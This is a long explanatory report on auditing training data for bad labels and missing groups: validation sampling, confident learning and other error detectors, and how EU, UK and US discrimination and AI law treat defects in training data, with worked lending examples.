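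Documents also go out of date. None of the 100 pages listed corrections or explained what happens to older versions. Gebru and colleagues recommend a new datasheet with every new version, and accept that constantly changing data would need different questions. Lineage records are easier to keep current, because the program that processes the data can add an entry every time it runs. But the program can't record why somebody introduced a filter, which a later reader often needs to know to decide whether to remove it.

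People may also fill in the boxes without thinking, and VIDS shows how easily this can happen. A program checks a dataset against 21 rules, and an annotation needs only a name or identifier plus either a date or a tool. Muthu and Shalen converted 100 chest scans to the format and passed every rule, although the annotator field contains only "Radiologist Panel" because the original collection had hidden the radiologists' identities. They acknowledge that their standard can't make a bad dataset good, but argue that it makes the gaps visible. This works if people read the entries and don't just check whether the dataset passed. Entries that an outsider can check, such as a count or a date, are also harder to fill with empty phrases than a general question about bias.

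The strongest objection concerns collections of web text and images, which are too large for anyone to read through and come from people nobody can ask about their background. No one could write a full datasheet for such a collection, but a program can still count what it contains. Nayeem and Rafiei searched the captions of five image collections, one of which has about 700 million images, for the names of countries and cities. The United States came first in four of them, with between 14 and 21 per cent of the captions that pointed to a single country, and countries with larger economies generally appeared more often. The count showed which countries the captions described, while the existing documentation gave only their source.

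The same approach works for languages, as the figures in *ATLAS* show. A program can count the data by language, so a company can't cite the size of its training data as a reason for not publishing each language's share. But a caption that mentions Japan may describe a restaurant in Paris, and counting captions doesn't show whether they are accurate. Somebody has to look at some of the images to find that out.

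## How can checking a sample of the data uncover bad labels and missing groups?

Validation sampling means checking a sample of a dataset's records against a more reliable source. A lender might compare 400 of its repayment records with bank statements, and a hospital might ask doctors to reread the charts behind 400 diagnoses. If the sample is random, its share of wrong labels estimates the share in the whole dataset.

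Checking only the records that are easiest to look up can leave the error rate of the whole dataset very uncertain. Suppose an auditor checks the most convenient 40 per cent of records and finds that 10 per cent of them are wrong. The overall error rate could then be anywhere from 4 per cent, if every unchecked record is right, to 64 per cent, if every one is wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes such bounds from the much narrower intervals that a random sample makes possible.

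### How many records to check

To estimate an error rate of about *p* to within *d* either way, with 95 per cent confidence, the auditor needs

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

records. For an error rate of 10 per cent and a margin of 3 percentage points, *n* is 384. But a random sample of 384 holds only about 19 people from a group that makes up 5 per cent of the dataset, and for them the margin is about 13 points either way. If 2 of the 19 records are wrong, a method suited to small numbers (the Wilson interval) gives a range of 3 to 31 per cent. The labels for that group could be nearly clean, or almost a third of them could be wrong.

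The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample from each group, which is called stratified sampling. A large group needs 384 records, but a group of only 1,000 needs 278, because the sample covers a good part of the group. (The correction divides *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1)/*N*, where *N* is the size of the group.) Suppose the lender does this and gets the following results.

| | Group A | Group B |
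|---|---|---|
| Records in the files | 19,000 | 1,000 |
| Records checked | 384 | 278 |
| Wrong labels found | 15 | 33 |
| Estimated error rate | 3.9% | 11.9% |
| 95% interval | 2.0% to 5.8% | 8.6% to 15.1% |

The difference between the groups is 8 percentage points, with an interval from about 4 to 12, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor would need about 770 records from each of two large groups to measure a difference to within 3 percentage points when both error rates are near 10 per cent.

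In the pooled sample, 7.3 per cent of labels are wrong, but this overstates the error rate across all the files because group B makes up a much larger share of the sample than of the files. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) checked 1,000 of 19,405 publications that an automated system had classified, and weighted each checked record by the number of records it represented. Weighting the pooled sample in the same way, with about 49 for each record in group A and 3.6 for each in group B, gives an error rate of 4.3 per cent.

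Checking a separate sample from each recorded label shows which kind of error is more common. Suppose group B's files contain 480 repayments and 520 defaults. The lender checks 200 of the defaults and finds that 46 of those borrowers (23 per cent) had repaid, and all the repayments it checks are correct. About 120 of the 520 defaults are then false, so group B has about 600 true repayers. The share of true repayers recorded as defaulters is 120/600, or 20 per cent, with an interval of roughly 17 to 23 per cent. Methods that correct for label errors during training require this share, not the 23 per cent of recorded defaults that are false.

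Stratifying by label also helps when one label is rare. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* gives the example of a disease that affects 2 per cent of patients. A random sample of 500 charts would contain about 10 sick people, and if the records identified 9 of them, the interval for the true positive rate would run from about 60 to nearly 100 per cent. Drawing half the charts from patients whose records show the disease gives a much better estimate. In *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification*, the most efficient designs also sampled extra records with whichever value was less common.

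An auditor who checks the results after every few records and stops once a difference appears will find too many false differences, because ordinary confidence intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses confidence sequences, which remain valid whenever the auditor stops. It divides records into strata by label and other recorded details, and has reviewers first check large strata where the result is still uncertain.

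### Deciding what the right answer is

Reviewers need a written definition of each label before they start. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares two projects that rechecked the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The first had annotators draw a box around every noticeable object and found 11.1 per cent of the original labels wrong. The second had annotators accept or reject labels suggested by models and found 15.7 per cent wrong. The choice of method therefore changed the measured error rate by far more than sampling error would in a large audit.

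A pilot helps find such ambiguities early. *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* describes reviewers who checked a first batch of medical charts, revised their instructions and measured how well they agreed before starting the main review.

The reviewers shouldn't see the recorded label, because people easily accept an answer that is already in front of them. Whether to also hide the person's group depends on the task. A doctor can usually reread an X-ray without knowing the patient's race, but the workers who rated tweets called fewer of them offensive once they knew the likely dialect.

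A language model is a risky substitute for human reviewers. Guo had one person label images from ImageNet-A, a harder collection, without seeing the original labels. That person judged 10 per cent of the original labels wrong (interval 5 to 16 per cent), while two models acting as judges judged only 4 per cent wrong and missed most of the errors.

### Agreement between reviewers

Having several people check each record shows how far the result depends on who did the checking. The simplest measure is the share of records on which they agree, but people agree fairly often by luck when most labels are right. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

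κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The two ImageNet projects agreed on whether the label was right for 86 per cent of images. They would have agreed on 77 per cent if they had rejected labels at random at their actual rates of 11.1 and 15.7 per cent, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only about 0.4. The figures also imply that both projects rejected the label for only about 6 per cent of images. Fleiss's kappa extends the measure to more than two reviewers.

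A high kappa doesn't show that the reviewers are right. If three people each misjudge 10 per cent of records independently, the majority label is wrong about 2.8 per cent of the time. If all three misjudge the same records, for example because none of them knows the dialect, they agree perfectly and the majority label is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Adding a fourth person with the same background won't help. The auditor needs somebody who knows the dialect, or a better source. The auditor should also calculate agreement for each group separately, because good agreement on a large group's records can hide poor agreement on a small group's.

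Reviewers' mistakes also distort the estimate. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong and reviewers misjudge 5 per cent of records at random, they will report 14 per cent of labels as wrong (0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 5). A group whose records are harder to judge can therefore seem to have worse labels than it does.

### Confident learning

Checking records by hand is slow, so auditors often use a program to suggest which labels are wrong. The best-known method is confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang published in 2021 and which the software package Cleanlab implements. As *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2023) explains, it estimates how often each true label turns into each recorded one, removes the suspicious records and retrains the model. In more detail:

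1. Split the records into parts, and use a model trained on the other parts to make predictions for each one, so that no model judges a record it has learned from.
2. For each label, take the records that carry it and average the probability that the model gives to that label. This average is the label's threshold.
3. Count a record as a suspected error if the model's probability for a different label reaches that label's threshold.
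4. Turn the counts into estimated error rates, then remove or recheck the most suspicious records.

Suppose borrowers recorded as having repaid have an average predicted repayment probability of 0.7. The program will flag a borrower recorded as having defaulted whose predicted repayment probability is 0.75, because that is above the average.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) compared confident learning with a full human review. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Its creators never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own, and seven students spent about two years checking every page. On a sample of 1,500 pages, the reviewers' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.74.

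The review found that 11.8 per cent of labels in the 40,000 test pages were wrong or doubtful. Larson and Leach then ran confident learning with eleven models. Its estimates of the share of bad labels ranged from 2.0 to 6.0 per cent. With the default settings, it found between 10.5 and 22.8 per cent of the bad labels, and between 40 and 57 per cent of the pages it flagged had a bad label. The most accurate model produced the lowest estimate and found the smallest share of the bad labels.

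Confident learning checks labels with a model trained on those same labels, so it can miss errors that follow a pattern, as they do in RVL-CDIP. Of the "letters" that reviewers moved to another category, 84 per cent were memos. A model trained on thousands of memos labelled as letters learns to classify such pages as letters. About 31 per cent of the letter labels in the test pages were bad, and confident learning found an eighth of them.

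The human review is imperfect too. The reviewers knew each page's recorded category, and some of the "errors" depend on where Larson and Leach drew the line between two categories. Checking a sample can also miss errors that reviewers don't yet recognise, and a confidence interval doesn't allow for these. An earlier check of 16,000 training pages put the error rate at 8.1 per cent, not counting pages that fit two categories, while the full review found 9.0 per cent on the same basis. That gap is larger than the sampling error of about 0.4 points. Larson and Leach suggest that people notice some patterns, such as press releases filed under two different categories, only after seeing many pages.

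### Errors that a whole group shares

*Data quality dimensions for fair AI* (2023) notes that confident learning assumes the chance of a label error depends only on the true label. Label bias breaks this assumption. Suppose 90 of 100 freelancers in group B repay, but clerks record 60 of those 90 as defaulters. If the features reveal that someone is a freelancer in group B, the model predicts a 30 per cent chance of repayment. The program misses all 60 false defaults because their predicted repayment probability of 0.3 is below the 0.7 threshold for repayment. It flags the 30 correctly recorded repayers because their predicted default probability of 0.7 is above the 0.6 threshold for default. Deleting the flagged records would leave no freelancer in group B recorded as having repaid.

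Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, found something similar in a simulation of 10,000 people. They recorded 40 per cent of the minority's true positives as negatives and 20 per cent of the majority's true negatives as positives, and made the features relate to the outcome differently in each group. Ordinary confident learning removed many of the minority's correctly labelled positives, leaving a larger share of the minority's true positives mislabelled than random deletion would have.

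Their remedy is to run the procedure separately for each group, with its own model and thresholds. This found far more of the errors in the minority's labels. They also tested it on posts about young adults and older people that annotators had labelled as hate speech or not, using a more careful eight-part rating as the truth. It found more of the errors than ordinary confident learning did, and a similar share of its flags were correct. But the method still assumes that, within a group, errors depend only on the true label, so it could also miss an error that affects only group B's freelancers.

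A program may also make the opposite mistake, flagging more errors in one group only because that group's records are harder. When Parikh and colleagues applied confident learning to outlines of skin lesions, before adding any bias of their own, it estimated error rates of 13.9 per cent for lighter skin and 27.2 per cent for darker skin. They could not tell how much of the difference came from the annotators' habits and how much from harder images.

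Another type of detector estimates how much each training record contributed to a model's mistakes on test records. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, relabelled a fifth of the nines in a set of handwritten digits as fours. At one setting, their method caught almost 90 per cent of the false labels and flagged 0.4 per cent of the correct ones. However, the false labels affected one digit rather than one group of people, and the researchers added no errors to the test labels. If the test labels had the same bias as the training labels, the method would misidentify which of the model's predictions were mistakes, and so look for the wrong causes.

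### The label-swap audit

A large neural network can memorise its training data so that its predictions match every label, even the wrong ones. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, therefore look for wrong labels using the gradient, which describes how training on one record would change each of the network's weights. Memorising a label shrinks the gradient, but they argue that it doesn't erase the gradient's pattern. Their label-swap audit compares a record's pattern with the average pattern for each label, temporarily gives the record the closest other label, and flags the record if the new label fits better.

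One test of the audit used photographs that people had labelled carelessly, leaving 39.4 per cent of the labels wrong. The network had memorised nearly all of the errors, so its predictions disagreed with only 0.6 per cent of the labels. The audit flagged 28.9 per cent of the labels, and about 97 per cent of its flags were right. Across eleven sets of noisy labels, the number of records it flagged was, on average, 74 per cent of the number of errors, compared with 93 per cent for confident learning. But 94 per cent of the audit's flags were right, against 85 per cent for confident learning, so its count is a better minimum estimate of the number of errors. The audit took 14 seconds, while confident learning took about 23 minutes because it had to train four more models. A hospital could use the audit without handing over any patient's record, because an outside auditor needs only a few summary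 numbers for each one.

The audit is weakest where two labels are easy to confuse. In a collection with 100 categories, it found 54 per cent of the errors that confused one broad type of object with another, but 28 per cent of those within a type. Labelling errors that are biased against a group may often involve close calls, such as a blunt but harmless tweet or a mild case of a disease. The experiments did not include errors concentrated in one group of people, so they don't show whether the audit would find them.

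None of these programs can replace a random sample, but they can make one more efficient. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* explains that reviewers can use a model's confidence to divide records into strata even if it is badly calibrated, because the random draw within each stratum makes the estimate valid. Suppose a program flags 60 of group B's 1,000 records, and reviewers find that 30 of the 60 are wrong. They also check a random 200 of the 940 unflagged records and find 20 wrong, which implies about 94 errors among the 940. The group's error rate is then about 12.4 per cent. Reviewers who checked only the flagged records would have found about a quarter of the errors and put the rate at 3 per cent.

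In ImageNet, 61 per cent of the images that 66 classifiers all get wrong are mislabelled, according to the first relabelling project. They are a good place to look for wrong labels, but checking only these images would miss about four-fifths of them.

### AEquity

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) introduces AEquity, a method that examines groups instead of single records. The researchers take a small sample with equal numbers from each group and train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then rebuilds it from them. They measure the rebuilding error at several sample sizes, fit a curve, and use how sharply it bends to calculate a value called AEq, on a scale where each extra point means twice as many records. A higher value means a group is harder to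 learn and needs more or better data.

If patients with the same label have very different AEq values in two groups, the label may not mean the same thing in both, and the researchers recommend trying a different label. They recommend collecting equal numbers from each group if combining the groups doesn't raise the AEq value, and concentrating on the group that is harder to learn if it does.

They tried this on data from 1,024 patients in the care management study. When high total cost defined the high-risk patients, the AEq values of Black and white patients differed by 0.47. When the number of active chronic conditions defined them, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. AEquity therefore identified the target that Obermeyer and colleagues had found to be fairer, without a separate measure of health. A difference in AEq values is a useful warning sign, but two groups can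 be equally easy to learn and still have labels of unequal quality.

On chest X-rays, the researchers used AEq values to decide whose images to add to the training data. The gap in AUC between Black and white patients shrank for all nine findings, by 29 to 96.5 per cent. Some of these improvements are less impressive in absolute terms. For atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and from 0.69 to 0.70 for white patients. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), the gap shrank but AUC fell for both groups, from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients and from 0.67 to 0.63 for white patients. With a larger and more accurate model, AEquity recommended no change to the mix of patients for four of the nine findings.

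A third test, which used data from a national health survey to predict deaths, is harder to interpret. The published AEq values were 7.0 for white people, 6.6 for Black people and 7.0 for the two groups together. Under the method's rule, white people were the harder group to learn, yet the researchers added records of Black people. The gap in AUC narrowed, but the researchers had also changed the target from death within one year to death within five, so the extra records may not be the only cause.

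### Missing groups and unrecorded membership

A sample from a dataset can show that a group is underrepresented, but only by comparison with an outside figure, such as a census. If none of 384 randomly drawn records belongs to a group, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the group makes up less than about 0.8 per cent of the dataset (roughly 3 divided by the sample size). To find out who was left out, it is better to sample from the population the dataset was meant to cover and check who is missing. The lender could draw 200 people from each group in its register of applications and look for them in the training file. If it finds 180 from group A and 60 from group B, it can investigate why each of the 160 missing people, 140 of them from group B, was excluded.

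These checks require knowing who belongs to which group, which many datasets don't record. An auditor can still stratify by details in the files, such as language, branch, date or the clerk who entered the record. Alternatively, the auditor can ask the people in the sample which group they belong to. This intrudes on a few hundred people instead of everyone, but those who reply may differ from those who don't.

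Records of which group a person belongs to can also be wrong. *Racial Misclassification of American Indian and Alaska Native People* reports that 17.7 per cent of the people in a medical study had the wrong race on file. The researchers found this by linking several sets of health records with birth and death records and reading doctors' notes. Smoking was less common among the misclassified people, and leaving the errors uncorrected would have changed the study's estimate of how many people smoked.

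If an auditor has only an estimate of each person's group, such as one from BISG, they can use it to decide whom to sample and then establish each sampled person's actual group. *Survey design and analysis considerations when utilizing misclassified sampling strata* examines this kind of design. Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 people belong to group B, and 1,500 people are flagged as likely members, of whom 700 are. The other 300 members are among the remaining 18,500 people. Drawing 400 people from each set yields about 193 members of group B, against 40 in a simple random sample of 800. But only six or seven of the 193 come from the larger set, and they represent 30 per cent of the group. Each of them counts for about 46 people, so one wrong label among them changes the estimated error rate for group B by nearly 5 points.

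## What does the law require of those who train models on such data?

A lender's legal duty to deal with wrong labels or missing groups in its files depends on where it operates and how it uses the model. Discrimination law governs decisions about people, so it can apply when somebody is denied a loan, a job or medical care because of a model trained on such files. The European Union's AI Act regulates training data directly, but those rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, federal agencies have abandoned the legal doctrine that best fits unintended bias, but some states still enforce it.

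### Direct and indirect discrimination

In EU and UK law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a sensitive attribute. A lender that charges women more because they are women discriminates directly, even if it means no harm. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage and whoever applies the rule can't justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ride-hailing company whose face-recognition system makes more errors for some groups. The company might argue that it has no other feasible way to keep passengers safe.

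Direct discrimination generally cannot be justified, though age is a partial exception. Making predictions more accurate is not a defence. In *Test-Achats*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers may not use sex to set premiums, although sex helps to predict claims.

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is narrower than direct discrimination because it requires either intent to discriminate or open use of the attribute. Disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that a neutral job requirement can be unlawful if it excludes far more Black than white applicants and has little to do with the job. An employer that shows a business necessity can still lose if another requirement would serve the same purpose with less harm.

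Any of the defects in training data could lead to a claim of indirect discrimination or disparate impact, since such a claim starts from an unequal result. A lender can try to justify a feature by showing that it predicts defaults. But if clerks wrongly recorded some of group B's repayments as defaults, a feature that reveals group membership will seem to predict defaults, and nobody can tell from the lender's own files whether the justification is genuine.

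### When a proxy counts as the attribute itself

Because direct discrimination is so hard to defend, it matters whether relying on a proxy can count as direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues argue that it can, even without intent, if the feature is "inextricably linked" to the sensitive attribute (proxy capacity) and significantly influenced the worse outcome (proxy use).

The clearest links between a proxy and a protected attribute come from biology or law. In *Dekker*, the Court of Justice treated a decision based on pregnancy as direct sex discrimination. In a country where same-sex couples can't marry, a credit model that rewards marriage would discriminate directly against them. *James v Eastleigh*, a British case, concerned a swimming pool that gave free entry to people over the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The policy was direct discrimination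 because it disadvantaged only men, even though it affected only those aged 60 to 64.

UK courts require this "exact correspondence", meaning that everyone the rule harms must have the attribute, though the rule need not harm everyone who has it. The Court of Justice is less strict. In *WABE*, it held that a workplace ban on all visible political, philosophical or religious signs was not direct discrimination, but that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be, even though it would also affect people who wear such signs for political reasons. The court gave weight to some religions' requirement to wear a head covering.

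Weerts and colleagues suggest asking whether the feature would have been different but for the attribute, a test that fits most of these cases. The man of 62 would have reached pension age if he had been a woman. A postcode is only statistically related to ethnicity, so using it would normally be indirect discrimination at most.

This legal test is narrower than the usual statistical tests for proxies. Weerts and colleagues think "husband" and "wife" in the Adult census records are almost certainly inextricably linked to sex. They doubt that birth in Laos would meet the test for race, although all 23 people in the data born there belong to one racial category. In *Jyske Finans*, the Court of Justice refused to presume a person's ethnic origin from their country of birth. Birth in Haiti, which Nirek Sharma's test flagged as a proxy for being Black, would probably fail the legal test for the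 same reason.

A combination of features can also be inextricably linked to an attribute. If a school once admitted only boys but now admits girls too, knowing that someone attended it may reveal little about their sex, but attendance combined with being over a certain age could identify only men. It is unclear how complicated a combination the courts will accept. In the earlier example of 200 loan applicants, a model that refused everyone who rented and applied online would refuse 10 people from group A as well as 50 from group B, so it would not meet the British test.

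A feature that is merely part of the background does not count as proxy use. A British tribunal rejected the sex discrimination claim of a woman whose manager dismissed her after their relationship ended. She argued that he would not have dismissed her but for her sex, but the tribunal found that he did so because the relationship had broken down. Similarly, a diagnostic model doesn't discriminate directly just because someone could predict race from the X-rays it receives.

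| How the model comes to disadvantage a group | EU and UK law | US law |
|---|---|---|
| It uses the sensitive attribute itself | Direct discrimination | Disparate treatment |
| Someone chose a proxy in order to harm the group | Direct discrimination | Disparate treatment |
| It relies on an inextricably linked feature, without intent | Direct discrimination | Usually disparate impact |
| It relies on a correlated feature, without intent | Indirect discrimination, unless justified | Disparate impact, unless justified and where the statute allows such claims |

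The first row also limits the remedies available to a lender, since it covers setting a separate threshold for each group.

The UK's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, has examined LinkedIn's tools for targeting job advertisements. The ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, which announces a talk by the regulator's AI compliance lead, describes how current employer, education and group membership can act as proxies. An algorithm that uses them could steer women towards care or administrative jobs and men towards better-paid technical ones. The announcement treats this as a risk of indirect discrimination. That fits the British test because few employers or colleges have only men or only women, so an advertiser could still try to justify the targeting.

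### What the EU AI Act requires of training data

Article 10 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include tools that assess creditworthiness or rank job applicants, and many medical devices. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must ensure that the training, validation and test data all meet the article's quality criteria. These criteria address some data defects more fully than others.

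| Defect | What Article 10 requires |
|---|---|
| Too few records about a group | Data that are "sufficiently representative", with suitable statistical properties for the groups concerned |
| Wrong labels | Data as free of errors as possible, and proper management of labelling and cleaning |
| A label that measures the wrong thing | A statement of what the provider assumes the data measure |
| Outdated records | No limit on age, but the data must be relevant and suit the setting in which people will use the system |
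| Proxies | No explicit mention, but the provider must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination |

The provider must take steps to detect, prevent and reduce any such biases. It must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and decide how to address them. Article 10 requires particular attention to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, for example when police patrols generate the crime records used to direct later patrols.

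The Act sets no numerical threshold for any of these criteria, so it is unclear whether "sufficiently representative" means matching each group's share of the population or having enough records from each group. The required documentation should at least show the provider's choices, and the Act's list of documents mentions datasheets.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on managing bias and another on the quality of datasets. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, gives the late arrival of standards as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems, but it leaves the main criteria in Article 10 unchanged. According to Cuatrecasas'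 *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amending law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data to look for bias | Already applies |
| Article 10, for uses such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 10, for products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
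| Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Duties for other older high-risk systems | Only after a significant change in design |

The rule in the last row may discourage private companies from updating their models. A lender that starts using a credit model in November 2027 can keep it indefinitely without meeting Article 10, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. If retraining on recent data counts as a significant change, the lender can avoid the duty by continuing to use an outdated model.

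In the meantime, discrimination law still applies to the model's decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires personal data to be accurate. That helps a borrower whose file wrongly shows a default, but it doesn't require the lender to check whether such errors are more common in one group.

### The federal retreat in the United States

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order changed what agencies enforce, though it could not repeal a statute. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed references to disparate impact from its guidance. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the Consumer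 Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which once used BISG to check car loans for discrimination, told Congress it had stopped using disparate impact and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

The CFPB then rewrote the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July 2026, states that the Act does not recognise the "effects test", another name for disparate impact. Under the new rule, a neutral feature is unlawful only if it functions as a proxy that someone designed or applied intending to help or harm a group. A model that learns by itself to use postcodes as a proxy for race would not meet that description.

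The legal dispute is about the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other attributes. The CFPB argues that the Act lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court relied on when it allowed disparate-impact claims under employment, age-discrimination and housing laws. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report, in which the committee expected courts and agencies to be free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows such claims. Since its 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

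The two sides also disagree about how lenders behave. One industry group told the CFPB that lenders have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers. Lenders can act on that incentive only if they can recognise creditworthy borrowers, which is harder when borrowers' files contain false defaults. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change, and many argued that disparate impact is especially important as lenders adopt AI. The CFPB was concerned that the doctrine deters innovation and leads some lenders to consider race when designing their policies, to avoid liability.

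The regulation does partly address outdated data. A lender that uses age in a credit-scoring system must regularly check that the system still predicts risk, for example by comparing recent applicants with those used to validate it. The rule doesn't require a separate check for each group.

Two lawsuits challenge the changes. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes one, in which the National Fair Housing Alliance is asking a federal court in Washington, DC, to strike down the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the other on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair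 Lending Enforcement* (2026).

### What the states still enforce

The CFPB's rule doesn't change state law. In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, published the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that disparate impact remains part of federal and state civil rights law, and that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite what Congress passed. They also warn companies that their states intend to keep enforcing existing duties, though the guidance creates no new ones.

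Massachusetts had already applied the doctrine to a model. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the state's attorney general. Its lending model used the cohort default rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. The attorney general alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest had also automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card, and had trained models on discretionary human decisions without testing the models for disparate impact.

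The case therefore involved two of the defects in training data, a proxy and labels that could carry the biases of earlier decision-makers. Lenders that use the cohort default rate also judge applicants by what other people from their college did. But a settlement is not a court ruling, so it doesn't establish that using such a feature is always unlawful. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* cites the case as a reason for lenders to expect more of their legal risk to come from states and private lawsuits.

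Colorado, by contrast, has loosened its requirements. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops mandatory impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

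The remaining requirements mostly concern transparency. According to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), developers must tell the companies that use their systems the categories of training data used and the systems' known limitations. People who receive an unfavourable decision can ask for human review and have incorrect personal data corrected, but correcting one applicant's file won't repair a model that learned from thousands of other wrong records. If a system leads to discrimination under existing state law, the developer and the company using it share liability according to fault.

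Colorado's new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). It is uncertain how soon the state will enforce it. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI has put enforcement on hold. The state's detailed rules were also still in draft in late October. Crenshaw (2026) complained in the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the attorney general had promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

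### Testing for bias with restricted data

A lender can't compare its error rates for different ethnic groups unless it knows its customers' ethnicity. The GDPR generally forbids using data on ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other "special categories". Sex and age are not on the list, so a European lender can test for gaps between men and women much more easily than between ethnic groups. Estimating ethnicity from surnames is unlikely to avoid the ban, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that reveal such a trait indirectly have the same protection. Customers can give explicit consent, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

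The AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to companies that use high-risk systems, and to those that develop or use other AI systems and models. All of them must meet strict conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough to find and correct the bias.
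- The company protects the sensitive data with strong security, such as replacing names with codes, and controls and records who has access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is earlier.
- The company records why it needed the sensitive data.

The argument for the exception is that a company has to measure a gap before it can correct it. The Omnibus describes detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest, because it protects people from discrimination. The argument against the exception is that a file listing customers' ethnicity or sexual orientation can leak, and that the company holding it could use it to discriminate. GALA's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the European Parliament called for stricter conditions, in line with the joint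 opinion that the EU's data protection authorities had given on the proposal in January 2026, which the National Law Review summarises. The final text allows companies to use the data only where "strictly necessary".

These conditions could make good testing harder. An outside auditor may count as another party, in which case the company would have to run the tests itself. Deleting the data once the bias is corrected also makes it harder to notice if the gap returns, as it can when circumstances change. A company could keep the totals for each group, but it would need people's group membership again for the next test. Asking only a random sample of people for their group membership, as in validation sampling, would reduce how much sensitive information the company holds.

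The wider permission also doesn't require anyone to look for bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out. A company can lawfully choose not to measure bias until Article 10 applies to it, if it ever does. UK law has a separate exemption for monitoring equality of opportunity. It covers data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but companies can't use it to make decisions about particular people.

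American lenders face a similar problem because they may not ask most borrowers about race, except to test their own compliance. Some commenters asked the CFPB to clarify whether lenders may also test themselves using estimated race. The 14 attorneys general name data collection as one way for organisations to make sure their practices are fair, but the CFPB has been reducing it. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a May 2026 rule on small-business lending dropped the reporting of prices, reasons for refusal, and detailed categories of race and ethnicity to cut lenders' costs. With only the broader categories, an auditor could compare loans to Asian business owners with loans to others, but could not tell whether Chinese and Filipino owners fare differently.
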